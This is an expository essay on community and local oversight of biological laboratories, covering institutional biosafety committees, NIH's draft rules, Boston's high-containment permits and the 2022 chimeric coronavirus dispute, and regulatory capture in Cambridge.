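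The headline figure of 2 percent is a little unfair, because 32 of the 100 institutions had no grants of this kind in the databases. Among the other 68, the minutes showed review of all the grants at 2 institutions, at least half at 11, fewer than half at 28 and none at 27. This is still a poor record, but a missing entry does not prove that nobody reviewed the work. Only 27 of the 100 institutions routinely named the organisms in their minutes, so a committee could have reviewed a project on plague without recording anything Hammond could match to the grant. Hammond concluded only that outsiders could not verify the oversight.

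Researchers surveyed hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010. According to Undark, many of those that responded failed to train their members, and many approved research through quick reviews without the full committee, both against NIH's rules. In 2010, nearly thirty institutions had no formal process for ensuring that relevant experiments reached the committee. Committees that didn't respond may well have been worse, since a committee that never meets is unlikely to answer a survey.

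NIH sometimes stepped in. After Adelman joined the Virginia Tech committee in 2007, NIH found that the committee was not working properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again. Adelman said researchers there had been used to "rubber-stamping". But Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark that the agency does not audit IBCs, because "that isn't really our role as a funder". NIH deals with problems as they come up, and without audits it may not hear of them.

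In October 2021 Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes of their biosafety committee meetings and permission to attend one. One medical college's email address for public enquiries rejected messages from the public. After six weeks no institution had sent minutes. Four eventually sent minutes and an invitation, a fifth had its minutes ready to post after almost five months, and one never replied.

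New York Medical College was one of the four. Its *Policy on Public Access of Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Meeting* (2021) is dated December 16, two months after Undark's first request. It replaced no earlier policy, so the college may have written it because a reporter asked. Eight institutions in one area are too few to represent the country, and universities in Georgia, North Carolina and Tennessee answered Undark faster. Still, a reporter who kept writing for months had a much better chance of getting minutes than a neighbour who wrote once.

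Adelman thinks IBCs can work well with a committed chair and a supportive university. But NIH hoped they would bring the local public into decisions, and he said, "I don't think that mission that NIH had in mind is fulfilled anywhere."

### Committees for hire

Many institutions now pay a company to run their IBC. The demand comes largely from trials of gene therapies and some vaccines, which put recombinant DNA into patients at clinics that have never needed a biosafety committee. Undark describes the industry as about six years old in 2022, but an executive of the Western Institutional Review Board, a company that already sold ethics reviews, told NIH's 2001 conference about its new IBC service. The service used the same core experts for many clinics and added at least two local members for each.

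By 2022 three companies ran more than 1,000 institutional biosafety committees between them. Clinical Biosafety Services, founded in 2017 with one client, had over 500. Its founder, Chris Jenkins, said clients paid around $6,000 a year and committee members earned about $150 a meeting. Advarra, another of the three, had experts who each sat on hundreds of committees. It also had a network of community members it could call on at short notice in every major American city, and it aimed to review proposals within six business days.

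These committees easily pass the non-employment test because almost none of their members work for the clinic. They do less well on representation, since a member on call for a whole city may never have seen the clinic or met anyone who lives beside it. David Gillum, the chief safety officer of Arizona State University and a former president of the main American biosafety association, said companies had asked him to serve as a community member. He believed the companies were meeting NIH's requirements but wondered whether they truly represented the community.

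The community is also harder to define in a clinical trial. At the 2001 conference, the chair of the IBC at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia described patients who received an experimental gene therapy there and then returned to their own clinics. The committee had to advise staff at one of those clinics on precautions, because the virus that carried the genes might spread to them. Residents near the hospital had no special claim to speak for those workers.

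Critics see a conflict of interest in these companies, because one that often rejects proposals could lose customers to one more willing to approve them. Daniel Eisenman of Advarra replied that pay does not depend on the committee's decision, and that approving work improperly would damage the company's reputation and make its reviews less valuable.

A member who earns $150 whatever the decision has no financial reason to approve a particular protocol, but the company still wants the client to renew, and the first part of this reply doesn't address that. The second part is better, because a clinic that needs NIH's trust, or fears an accident, has good reason to avoid a reviewer known for approving anything. But clients also like speed and few objections, and until recently outsiders found it very hard to compare one company's reviews with another's.

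University committees have a conflict of interest too, since they review the institution that appoints them. When Adelman became chair, he was seeking tenure, which depended on senior colleagues, and he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their plans were not good enough. A commercial reviewer would not have faced this conflict.

### Minutes on the web

NIH has since made the minutes much easier to get. In March 2025 it announced that institutions would have to post them online (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025). Institutions must post the minutes of every IBC meeting held on or after June 1, 2025, on their own public websites, even if a company runs the committee. In 2021, Columbia's spokesman at first refused to let Undark attend a meeting. Anyone can now read the Columbia committee's minutes, which name the people present.

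The rule helps most with the problem Hammond encountered, because a resident can now find out whether a committee meets without anyone's cooperation. It has not yet drawn an audience at every institution, and Rosalind Franklin University (2025) recorded in its September minutes that nobody had asked to attend.

Under NIH's draft template, minutes would have to give each member's name, role or expertise, and any outside affiliation, and institutions could not redact the names. A neighbour could then see whether the "local non-affiliated member" is, for example, a virologist at another university. The minutes would also summarise the research, the risks, the main points of discussion and the number of votes for and against. They would not have to attribute remarks, so readers could not tell what the community members said, if anything.

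### The 2026 draft

NIH's draft biosafety policy keeps the minimum of five members for each institutional biosafety committee, including two voting members from outside the institution. These two must still "represent the interest of the surrounding community" in health and the environment. NIH does not require them to live nearby or come from outside science, so a geneticist from elsewhere could fill one of the seats.

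One sentence from NIH could even exclude lay people. It says that a committee must have at least five members with "appropriate expertise" and the ability to assess research on biohazards. Read literally, this means all five need that expertise, including the two outsiders on a committee of minimum size. NIH more likely means that the five should have it between them, and could make this clear by adding the word "collectively".

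The draft also leaves open whether the unaffiliated members must attend meetings. NIH recommends that a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, include at least one of them. Because this is only a recommendation, a committee could approve research with neither community member present.

Delegated review is the larger change. Under the current rules, one member or a small group cannot approve research for the whole committee (NIH 2026, comparison table). The draft would allow this for several kinds of lower-risk work, including research on unmodified microbes in the second-lowest of four risk groups. The full committee would get notice of each approval and record it in the minutes, but the delegate would not have to be an outsider or consult one.

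Many committees have worked this way before. In GAO's survey, only 32 percent of public-sector chairs said the full committee always met to review research that needed approval, and 44 percent said the chair sometimes decided alone. The later surveys found similar shortcuts. There is a good case for allowing them openly, because a committee that spends less time on routine protocols can spend more on dangerous ones. But somebody has to decide that a protocol is routine, and under the draft, community members might learn of that decision only after the work was approved.

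NIH held six regional listening sessions before publishing the draft. Its list of other consultations includes three companies that run IBCs, among them Advarra, and the advocacy group Biosafety Now. The list doesn't include a separate meeting with community members, though some may have joined the sessions for individual committees.

NIH still described the policy as a draft on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page in September 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so the current rules should last until at least June 2027.

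### What reaches the committee

Residents can learn from public minutes what a committee discussed. The information test also covers whether the committee itself learns about the work, and IBCs rely heavily on researchers for that. In 1987, 35 percent of public-sector IBC chairs told GAO it was at least somewhat likely that research needing their approval was going on without their knowledge.

The chair of Montana State University's biosafety committee told GAO that he expected no proposals to release altered organisms in the next two years. But in June 1987 Gary Strobel, a researcher there, put genetically altered bacteria into 14 elm trees on campus, hoping to protect them from Dutch elm disease. The Environmental Protection Agency had told Strobel that he needed its approval first. He wrote to the biosafety committee almost a month after he had started. The chair had earlier written to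 every department to ask about such projects, but Strobel had not answered.

The committee decided that the bacteria probably contained no recombinant DNA, so the NIH Guidelines may not have applied, although federal pesticide rules did. Strobel destroyed the trees, and the university's president personally reprimanded him.

Louis Kirchhoff of the University of Iowa explained at the 2001 conference why such gaps persist. Researchers must tell the institution why they need radioactive material or laboratory animals before they can get them, but they can often start recombinant DNA work without requesting anything. The committee then learns of the experiment only if the researcher reports it.

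Committees also need people to check what researchers tell them. Gillum and Vogel (2022) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that biosafety offices have trouble filling jobs, which are often badly paid. Federal grants do not cover these salaries as part of a research project, so institutions have to find the money elsewhere. A short-staffed office may give the IBC incomplete or incorrect information, and an outside member without access to the laboratory is unlikely to notice.

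IBCs have improved on this test for the public since 2025, but less for their own members. NIH's draft would make institutions post reports of accidents, including many they would not have to send to NIH. That should help members and neighbours learn about accidents in work the committee knows about, but it would do little about undeclared experiments.

### What the outsiders can judge

A well-run IBC should do better on the competence test, because most of its members know the science and it can call in others who do. It is less clear what its community members can add. Undark watched one at work at Columbia, where a laboratory wanted to study the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The community member asked whether the laboratory's procedures would keep the two viruses from mixing. This was an excellent question, but the member had expertise in clinical research and would have been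 well placed to ask it on a committee anywhere in the country.

A resident without that training may notice other things. Participants in the 2001 conference thought a local person was more likely to ask whether anyone had told the fire department how to handle an emergency at the site. A person can ask this without knowing any biology, and a committee of virologists could easily forget to.

The two seats could therefore go to an outside scientist and a local resident. The scientist could challenge researchers' technical claims without having to work alongside them afterwards. The resident would need more help following the research. In 1987 only about a quarter of public-sector committees required researchers to describe their work in terms non-technical members could understand. Without such a rule, a lay member has to keep asking colleagues to explain the protocol, and may stop asking.

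Cambridge offers free training to residents who are about to join an IBC. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, told Undark about two people who had helped put flyers on cars near MIT, wrongly warning of bioweapons research in the area. Lipson explained how the city regulates laboratories and invited them to serve on an IBC. They declined, and he never heard from them again. He took this as a sign that openness had calmed them. They may also have been put off by the prospect of years of meetings about mouse experiments, with two votes on a committee that could have twenty members.

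## City review of high-containment laboratories

Boston requires a city licence for high-containment laboratories, the level 3 and level 4 facilities built for dangerous pathogens. This gives the city more power over a university's laboratory than the two outsiders on the university's biosafety committee, whom the university can outvote. Level 4 is for microbes such as Ebola virus, which kill many of the people they infect and which doctors may be unable to prevent or treat. City inspectors can check the airlocks, and the commission they work for can close the building, but a contagious pathogen that escaped could spread beyond the city.

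### Consent from the people next door

Daniel Branton's remark in 1976 that an organism escaping from Harvard would concern the whole world suggests an argument against letting a city decide:

1. A public body can accept a risk only for the people it answers to.
2. A contagious pathogen that escapes from a laboratory could harm people far from the city.
3. The city does not answer to those people.
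4. The city's approval therefore can't settle whether the research is acceptable.

The mismatch also affects how much caution a city will pay for. Suppose an escaped virus kills one in every thousand people in the United States. Boston, with about 675,000 of the country's 330 million people, would suffer about 675 of the 330,000 deaths, or 0.2 percent. If the city counted only deaths among its own residents, a precaution worth $500 million to the country would be worth about $1 million to Boston.

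However, neighbours are exposed first, so they have the strongest motive to scrutinise a laboratory. One Boston resident told CBS News in 2022, "I also will suffer the consequences" if a dangerous pathogen leaked. The neighbours' caution protects other people too, because a filter that keeps a virus from reaching the house next door also protects people in other states. Residents ask whether they and their families are safe, and rarely add up deaths for a whole city. Hardly anyone outside the laboratory faces a greater personal risk than its neighbours, so a risk low enough for them should usually be low enough for people further away.

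How well city review works depends on the pathogen. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so nearly all the victims of a leak would be close by. Ebola spreads between people, but mostly through contact with body fluids, and a city with good hospitals could probably contain an outbreak. A new influenza virus or coronavirus could reach another continent within days, and the laboratory's neighbours would be only slightly worse off than everybody else.

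The neighbours' motive is a good reason to let a city add precautions or refuse a laboratory, but not to treat the city's approval as sufficient, because residents may accept a risk for jobs that people elsewhere won't get.

### A laboratory beside Roxbury

After the 2001 anthrax letters, the federal government put billions of dollars into biodefense research. In September 2003 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a part of NIH, awarded Boston University about $120 million towards a $178 million laboratory with level 4 rooms, according to The Scientist's *Sparks fly on Boston lab plan*. The laboratory became the National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories (NEIDL). The mayor and the governor supported it, while hundreds of local scientists were divided over it.

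The site was on the university's medical campus in the South End, next to Roxbury, a poor and crowded neighbourhood where many residents are Black or Hispanic. Penn Loh, who ran a Roxbury group called Alternatives for Community and Environment, told The Scientist that the area was more densely populated than the surroundings of any comparable American site with a level 4 laboratory. An accident there could expose more people.

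Opponents also argued on environmental-justice grounds that poor and minority neighbourhoods already have more than their share of hazards and should not get another so that the whole country can benefit. This objection would stand even if the laboratory were as safe in Roxbury as anywhere else, so better filters can't answer it, though a different site might. The city later required any level 4 laboratory to pay for a community benefits programme supporting local health and safety. This is a partial answer at best, because nobody had asked the neighbourhood whether it wanted the exchange.

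The university's safety record counted against it. In 2004 three researchers in another of its laboratories caught tularaemia, a bacterial disease, while working with what they believed was a harmless vaccine strain. The public found out in January 2005. Tularaemia does not spread between people, so the neighbours were in little danger, but they now knew that an infection could go unannounced for months.

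### Anthrax, cattle and the worst case

Ten residents sued in state court in 2005 over Massachusetts's approval of an environmental report on the laboratory. The report's worst case was a release of anthrax, which would stay near the laboratory. The residents objected that the report had not considered a pathogen that could spread farther, from person to person, or a less crowded site. A judge agreed in 2006, and the state's highest court upheld the ruling in December 2007.

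The ruling required a better analysis but did not stop construction, and builders finished the laboratory in 2008. Residents had also sued NIH in federal court.

NIH had meanwhile drafted a new assessment comparing the Boston site with suburban and rural ones. One of the pathogens it covered was Rift Valley fever virus, which infects livestock as well as people. Because Roxbury has no cattle, the analysis found that the virus would infect more people in the suburbs or the countryside, and it ranked the crowded city as the safest place for the laboratory. That ranking may well be right for Rift Valley fever, but it could easily be reversed for a virus that spreads through the air between people, so the choice of pathogen largely determined the result.

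State officials under a new governor realised they did not know enough to judge the draft, so they asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to appoint experts to review it. The experts reported in late 2007 that the analysis was not sound. They found that NIH had not properly developed the worst-case scenarios and had not given enough information to compare the sites. A lay board in the same position should also find a qualified reviewer who doesn't work for the applicant.

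NIH's final assessment, in 2012, covered 13 pathogens and compared Boston with sites in Tyngsborough, Massachusetts, and Peterborough, New Hampshire. It found the risk to the public very low at all three. A federal judge accepted NIH's work in 2013. The opponents never got the laboratory moved, but without their lawsuits, officials might have continued to treat an anthrax leak as the worst case.

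### Boston's rules

Miller pointed out in *Boston to regulate research* that federal law in 2006 controlled who could hold the most dangerous pathogens but included no binding rules on biosafety. Boston proposed its own biosafety rules, and the Boston Public Health Commission, the city's health authority, adopted them unanimously that September despite objections from Harvard, the drug company Merck and the state's biotechnology council.

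The Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Laboratory Regulations* (2019) are the amended version. They require a permit for any laboratory at level 3 or 4, and for recombinant DNA work at level 2 or above, whoever pays for it. Several bodies have a part in a project at the NEIDL:

| Body | Part in the decision |
|---|---|
| The university's IBC | Reviews each project before the city does |
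| Boston Biosafety Committee | Reviews level 4 projects and advises the commission |
| The commission's executive director | Approves or refuses level 3 and level 4 projects |
| City council | Has 30 days to review level 4 projects and raise concerns |

Undark reported that the Boston Biosafety Committee must approve all work at levels 3 and 4, but the regulations give that decision to the executive director.

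Boston's rules correct one of the main weaknesses of the NIH Guidelines. A permit holder's IBC must include at least two unaffiliated people from the laboratory's community or an adjoining one, and the commission must approve one of them. A virologist from the other side of the country would not qualify. Adjoining communities can lie outside the city, so the rule allows some representation beyond Boston, but a coronavirus could spread much farther.

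Inspectors can arrive without notice. Permit holders must send the city all their IBC minutes every year and open at least one IBC meeting a year to the public. Boston University's *September 2024 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2024) record one of these open meetings and list at least six people from Harvard and one from the commission among the guests.

Boston also bans classified research on high-risk agents, because secrecy would prevent the commission from fully knowing what a laboratory does. If a permit holder withholds information as classified, the commission must revoke the permit and close the laboratories operating under it. These were demanding rules for a building that the government paid for as part of its defence against biological weapons.

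Another clause bans research that could make a high-risk agent more harmful, but only if the research has no protective, medical or other peaceful purpose. Nearly every academic experiment has such a purpose. The clause also forbids experiments that "reduce" an agent's resistance to treatment, though the drafters presumably meant "increase".

The fine for each violation is $1,000 a day, compared with $300 in Cambridge. If a violation is an immediate threat to public health, the executive director can close the laboratory at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

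### Who sits on the city's committee

The Boston Biosafety Committee has at least seven members. The executive director, who receives the committee's advice, also appoints its members for two years, can remove them only for cause, and chairs the committee or sends a deputy. The members must include scientists and community representatives, but the regulations do not fix how many of each, so the appointments determine whether it is a lay board.

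In late 2025, the Boston Public Health Commission was still advertising for community members on its *Biological Safety* page. Applicants should be Boston residents, preferably from the South End, Fenway or Chinatown, with about five hours a month available. The list omits Roxbury, where much of the opposition began. The committee is supposed to meet quarterly, but the commission cancelled the October 2025 meeting and promised to reschedule it.

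In 2015 the committee recommended that the university notify the council at least 30 days before starting any new level 4 project. Notice gives councillors time to ask questions or put pressure on the commission, but the regulations leave the decision with the executive director, so a council majority that disliked a project could not simply vote it down. In March 2022 a university official, Kate Mellouk, told Undark that the council had not yet used its 30-day review.

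Councillors could still try to change the law. In 2014 Councillor Tito Jackson, who represented Roxbury, proposed banning level 4 research in the city, but the council did not adopt the proposal. The Daily Free Press, a student newspaper, mentioned Jackson in its account of community leaders' long resistance to the laboratory.

### Four years to a permit

The university opened its laboratory in stages, and level 4 took much longer than the lower levels. According to BU Today's *NEIDL BSL-4 Lab Gets Green Light* (2017), researchers had by then been working at level 2 for five years and at level 3 since January 2014.

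*NEIDL Biosafety Level 4 Permit Application* (Farland, 2015), by the city's director of biological safety, describes how the committee reviewed all 18 documents in the application over eleven meetings. Two members took responsibility for each section. The committee sent its comments to the university, which revised the documents until the members were satisfied. This review was much closer than most outsiders on an IBC can manage.

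The committee then recommended approval on several conditions. The university had to show that it could isolate an exposed person and that it had trained its staff, and it had to write a procedure for its most tightly sealed type of cabinet. It also needed approval from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that regulates work with the most dangerous pathogens. Committee members thought the review needed someone who knew more about level 4 work, and the commission agreed to hire a consultant.

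CDC approved the laboratory in December 2016, but the city had not yet done so. The commission's executive director, Valdes Lupi (2017), wrote to the university in June that staff had turned over in the police, fire and ambulance services since their training at the laboratory, so some current staff might have missed it. She extended the review so that the university could train the newcomers and document how it would give the public accurate information in an emergency. The city gave its final approval that December, and work with Ebola and Marburg viruses began in 2018.

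Mellouk complained of delays and told Undark that the local rules "don't necessarily provide any additional safety". Leon Bethune, a commission official, replied that frequent local inspections gave an assurance that federal oversight alone could not. The permit records support Bethune on at least one point. Federal inspectors can examine an airlock, but they are unlikely to track which local firefighters have trained at the building. No emergency has tested that training, so it is hard to say whether it has made anyone safer.

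The city also reviews work at lower levels. It approved a level 2 project using complete DNA copies of the genomes of level 4 viruses and recommended that staff training cover the serious consequences if the safeguards failed or someone ignored them.

In 2019 Boston dropped its ban on recombinant DNA research with level 4 agents, as the commission's next director of biological safety, Muchohi (2019), explained to laboratory staff. Such projects now go through the full level 4 review. Cambridge, across the Charles River, still forbids recombinant DNA work at that level, but its ban gives residents little protection from an accident in Boston.

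### The coronavirus dispute of 2022

On October 14, 2022, Mohsan Saeed and colleagues at Boston University posted a paper about a chimeric coronavirus, one that combines parts of different strains. They had put the Omicron variant's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, onto the original strain from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. They wanted to know whether the spike explained why Omicron usually caused milder disease.

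The original strain killed all the infected mice, the chimera killed 80 percent, and Omicron killed none. The Daily Mail, a British newspaper, reported that the team had created a deadlier Omicron. The university answered that it had made the original virus less dangerous. Both descriptions fit the results, because the newspaper compared the chimera with Omicron and the university compared it with the original strain. The mice were of a type very sensitive to Covid, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) noted, so the 80 percent figure cannot be read as a death rate for people.

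The chimera also escaped immunity from vaccines, according to The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University’s COVID-19 research*. It is reasonable to worry about a virus that keeps most of the original's lethality and partly evades vaccines. But similar combinations had arisen in nature, Food and Drug Administration scientists had made comparable viruses with little controversy, and the university's virus never left its level 3 laboratory.

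The university had approval from its IBC and from the city, but not from NIH. NIAID said it had neither reviewed the experiments nor issued awards for them. Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* relayed a report that the institute had not known the work involved a chimeric strain. Ronald Corley, the laboratory's director, said the university didn't have to clear the experiment with NIH because the university had paid for it, though he admitted the rules were "a murky world".

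The paper had acknowledged five NIH grants, and on October 20 Lauer (2022), a deputy director of NIH, asked the university to explain why. Waters (2022), the university's head of research, replied that three should not have been listed. One of these had helped pay for the system the team used to build the virus, and another, held by a clinic in Florida, had produced a method the team borrowed. Neither had funded the experiment itself. The other two of the five had paid for laboratory equipment, so the paper was right to acknowledge them.

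Waters's reading of NIH's rules on acknowledgements was defensible. But under that reading, researchers could use federal money to build tools for making new viruses, then make a virus with them without telling federal reviewers, as long as the money for that last step came from a different account. Boston's permit rules do not have this gap. The city was apparently the only public authority that had approved any of this research, which is a strong argument for local review.

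The city's commission had most likely approved coronavirus research in general and may not have considered this particular virus. CBS News' *NIH probes whether Boston University COVID experiments should have triggered review* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the commission had approved a protocol the scientists submitted in March 2020. Omicron did not appear until November 2021. After the news broke, the commission went back to the application to confirm that the research had followed its protocols.

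The regulations require notice of any "new project or program" but do not say when a change to an approved project makes it a new one. Under Boston University's *Research Compliance Guidance on the Use of SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, researchers did not have to list variants on the IBC's form unless the variants raised the level of risk. They had to keep an inventory instead. That makes sense for variants already circulating outside the lab, but less sense for a virus assembled from two of them.

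The IBC was better informed. Boston University's *November 2022 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2022) record that it had approved the chimeras earlier that year, after review by a subcommittee on research that could be misused. A month after the scandal, the chair asked Saeed to name the exchanged genes and describe the experiments done on the chimeras, saying the purpose was to get a clear understanding of the genetic changes. The committee might be expected to have had that understanding before it first approved the chimeras. It approved the revised plan by 17 votes to none, subject to a few corrections.

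The subcommittee's reasoning was also flawed. It decided that this was not a gain-of-function study, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, because the chimeras were less harmful than "the parental viruses". In the mice, this was true of only one parent. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the experiments "unquestionably" gain-of-function work, but added that the term covers many harmless experiments and some dangerous ones. The useful question was how dangerous this virus might be, and the committee would have had to ask it before the mouse experiments began.

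Outsiders can check all this because the university was posting its IBC minutes years before NIH required it. In May 2025 the president ordered federal officials to develop a way to govern dangerous gain-of-function research that the government does not fund. This could eventually close the gap in federal oversight that Boston's rules had covered.

Boston University's *January 2025 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025) report that new federal guidance had moved the Covid-19 virus to level 2. The executive director's approval is required for individual projects only at level 3 and above, so a comparable experiment might no longer need it unless the university's own risk assessment placed the work at the higher level. Recombinant DNA work at level 2 would still need a permit. Boston, like Cambridge, relies on national experts to grade the hazard, so a lower grade can reduce the city's review without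 a vote in Boston.

### Davis, Frederick and Reedley

The University of California, Davis, had competed for a laboratory under the same federal programme in 2003. Davis residents organised against it, and their worries grew when a monkey disappeared from the university's primate centre that February. The city council also opposed the laboratory. It could not have refused a permit, because the state constitution exempts the university from most local land-use rules, but it could tell the federal government that the city did not want the laboratory.

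NIAID chose Boston and Galveston, Texas. Davis may have lost the award because of the opposition, or because the other proposals were better. If the opposition decided it, Davis residents avoided the risk of living beside the laboratory, but the country still got its level 4 laboratories, one of them in a much more crowded place. A city that refuses a laboratory protects its residents from an accident nearby, but it doesn't decide whether the laboratory gets built at all, which matters far more for a virus that can cross the country in a week.

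Frederick, Maryland, had even less power. It is next to Fort Detrick, an army post with federal laboratories at level 4, and a city cannot make the federal government apply for a permit. Around 2010 the city and county set up a Containment Laboratory Community Advisory Committee, whose members could hold public meetings, question laboratory officials and advise local leaders, but had no power to change the work. In July 2019 CDC ordered the army's infectious disease institute at the fort to stop its research on the most dangerous agents, partly because its system for decontaminating waste water was unreliable. The committee could ask for an explanation, but it lacked the access that let federal inspectors find the fault and the authority that let them act on it.

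The local government of Reedley, a small city in California's Central Valley, found a laboratory that federal and state agencies had missed. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a city code enforcement officer, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse contained an unlicensed laboratory belonging to a company that sold medical test kits. Officials later found about a thousand mice there, and containers labelled with the names of pathogens including HIV and the malaria parasite.

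The company had no NIH grant, so it did not need an IBC. Even Boston's rules might not have covered it, because they don't require a permit for level 2 work without recombinant DNA. An operator who wants to stay hidden is also unlikely to apply for a permit. Harper could see that something was wrong without knowing microbiology, because all it took was the authority to enforce the building code and a reason to be on that street.

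## Capture of citizen boards

The company in Reedley hid from the city, but most laboratories apply for permits and get to know their reviewers. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge, according to Cambridge Day. A committee that deals with the same applicants year after year may come to share their view of the risks. Its approvals would look the same whether the applicants had persuaded it with good evidence or captured it.

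The idea of capture owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in a 1971 article that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there. An essay in ProMarket objects that "as a rule" is an overstatement.

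Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offer a stricter definition. Rules, or the way officials apply them, must repeatedly turn away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to show three things:

1. What the public interest was, stated clearly enough that someone could prove the statement wrong.
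2. That policy moved away from it and towards the industry.
3. That the industry tried to cause the move, and did enough to explain a good part of it.

Proving capture takes more than showing that a company benefits from a rule, because nearly every rule benefits somebody. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which protected existing stations from new competitors. Scholars long treated this as a classic case of capture, but Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that listeners and manufacturers wanted the same decision, and that there is no evidence of improper pressure from the stations.

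Defining capture as intentional helps in deciding whom to blame, but not whether the neighbours are safe. Under this definition, a board whose members drift towards the industry's view without anyone pushing them isn't captured, though its decisions could be just as bad.

Capture can also be weak or strong. Suppose a permit system prevents $10 million of harm a year and costs $4 million to run. If capture reduces the benefit by $3 million, the public is still $3 million better off than with no system, and Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak. If capture reduces it by $7 million, the public is $1 million worse off, so the capture is strong and the city should scrap or replace the system.

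### Agreement, learning and compromise

The Cambridge Biosafety Committee would be captured if it made a habit of taking companies' word that safety rules were useless. For example, it might drop a rule that laboratories must check their workers' intestines for engineered bacteria because companies that had hardly done the checks, and wanted to save the money, said they were useless. Dropping the rule would not be capture just because it pleased the companies. The members might always have thought the checks pointless, or they might have learned from ten years of careful checks that found nothing. They might also have given up the checks in return for stricter treatment of waste, a compromise that gave the public something.

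Two questions help to tell a captured board from one that has learned something. The first is whether the members would have decided the same way if someone with nothing to gain had brought them the same evidence. The second is whether they would tighten the rule again if the evidence got worse, since people who changed their minds because they learned something can also change them back.

An industry can gain influence over a board by at least five routes, and each calls for a different observation:

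| Route | What would suggest capture | What would suggest persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Members who vote against applicants lose their seats | Members with secure seats vote the same way as the others |
| Information | The board approves work without checking the applicant's account | An outside reviewer with the full data reaches the same conclusion |
| Pay | Reviewers approve more when the client can hire someone else | Reviewers whom the client can't replace approve the same proposals |
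| Shared outlook | Members accept good news and discount equally strong bad news | Members tighten rules as readily as they loosen them |
| Taxes and jobs | Large employers get milder safety findings than small ones with the same plans | Officials openly accept a risk for the sake of jobs, and the safety finding stays the same |

Dependence on the industry for information is hard to judge because it can mislead even an honest board. Moss and Carpenter describe political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that regulators of a very complex industry may side with companies even while pursuing the public interest, because only the companies know enough.

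A shared outlook is harder still to detect, since the members may not notice it in themselves. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the new federal railroad commission. He expected the commission to take the "business and railroad view of things" more and more as it got older. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture.

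Capture through pay matters most for commercial biosafety committees, whose clients can hire a different committee. The evidence on capture in Cambridge is mostly about taxes and jobs.

### Biogen's bargain

When Biogen was choosing a site in 1980, the city's recombinant DNA law had lapsed by mistake. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, an article on Scheffler's research, reports that Biogen officials reminded the city to restore the rules, which suggests that the company was not trying to avoid oversight altogether.

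Biogen also let the city know it could go elsewhere. In its letter of inquiry, it called Cambridge "only a preference", and in October an executive spoke of "several viable options". McKibben (1980), in *The Gene-Splicers Return*, reported that Cambridge would lose about 100 potential jobs, 50 of them blue-collar, if the company went elsewhere. Harvard and MIT could not make this threat in 1976.

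Biogen's threat to leave was weaker than it sounded. Scheffler found internal documents in which the company's American scientific advisers insisted on a site close to Harvard or MIT. An executive had found nothing suitable in Somerville, officials in Malden were uneasy about the work, and the only plausible fallback was a ten-minute drive away. The city's negotiators presumably knew none of this, so they had to rely on Biogen's own account of how easily it could leave.

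Sullivan, the city manager, expected biotechnology in Cambridge to be "prominent and prosperous". He convened the biosafety committee to review the proposal and told it "not to obstruct such activity", but to set guidelines in conversation with the company. In 1976 he had asked the Cambridge review board whether the research might harm public health, and the board was free to answer yes. This time he came close to ruling out a refusal before the committee heard any evidence.

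This is the strongest sign of capture in the negotiation, but it isn't conclusive. Sullivan had his own reasons to want Biogen in Cambridge. The city had been losing factories for years, and in 1980 Massachusetts voters limited property taxes, which gave every city a new reason to seek commercial development. The company's hints about leaving may have made little difference to him.

The committee was also not the only check. The city council reactivated the Cambridge review board to draft rules for manufacturing, and The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality, Cambridge Style* (1980) reported that the rules might be strict enough to drive Biogen out. A former board member, speaking at a hearing as "Mrs. Average Citizen", said that she and her neighbours in East Cambridge were very frightened. Sheldon Krimsky wanted biotechnology companies to pay for state-certified consultants to check the waste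 water for escaped organisms.

One member of the reconvened board had an obvious conflict of interest because they also sat on the city agency that helped arrange a $4.5 million construction loan for Biogen. Still, the same member raised the zoning question, which the company can't have welcomed.

Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees but rejected a yearly permit review, which would have let the city withdraw approval for a site on which the company was about to spend millions. Biogen got its way, and the 1981 ordinance provided for a single approval followed by annual inspections.

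The council added more conditions during a three-hour debate. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* describes an amendment that made companies and universities share the cost of a professional enforcement staff. Councillor Saundra Graham asked, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?" Another amendment required laboratories to be "totally and completely free" of rodents and insects. Daniel Hayes, the review board's chairman, protested that nobody could keep every insect out of a building full of laboratory animals. Biogen's president said afterwards that the ordinance contained "no surprises".

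Deciding whether this was capture requires a measure of the public interest. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that the laws a legislature has passed can provide one. The 1977 ordinance is a better measure here than the 1981 ordinance, because the city wrote it before any biotechnology company had arrived. Biogen helped to shape the 1981 ordinance, so it can't be used for this purpose.

By that measure, the 1981 ordinance was mostly stricter. It added permits, special controls on large cultures, a ban on releases into the sewers and a paid staff. Cambridge Day also describes the system for companies as stricter than the original guidelines for universities. However, Robert Neer, who chaired the committee that developed the ordinance, recalled that the rules "turned out to be pretty easy to follow".

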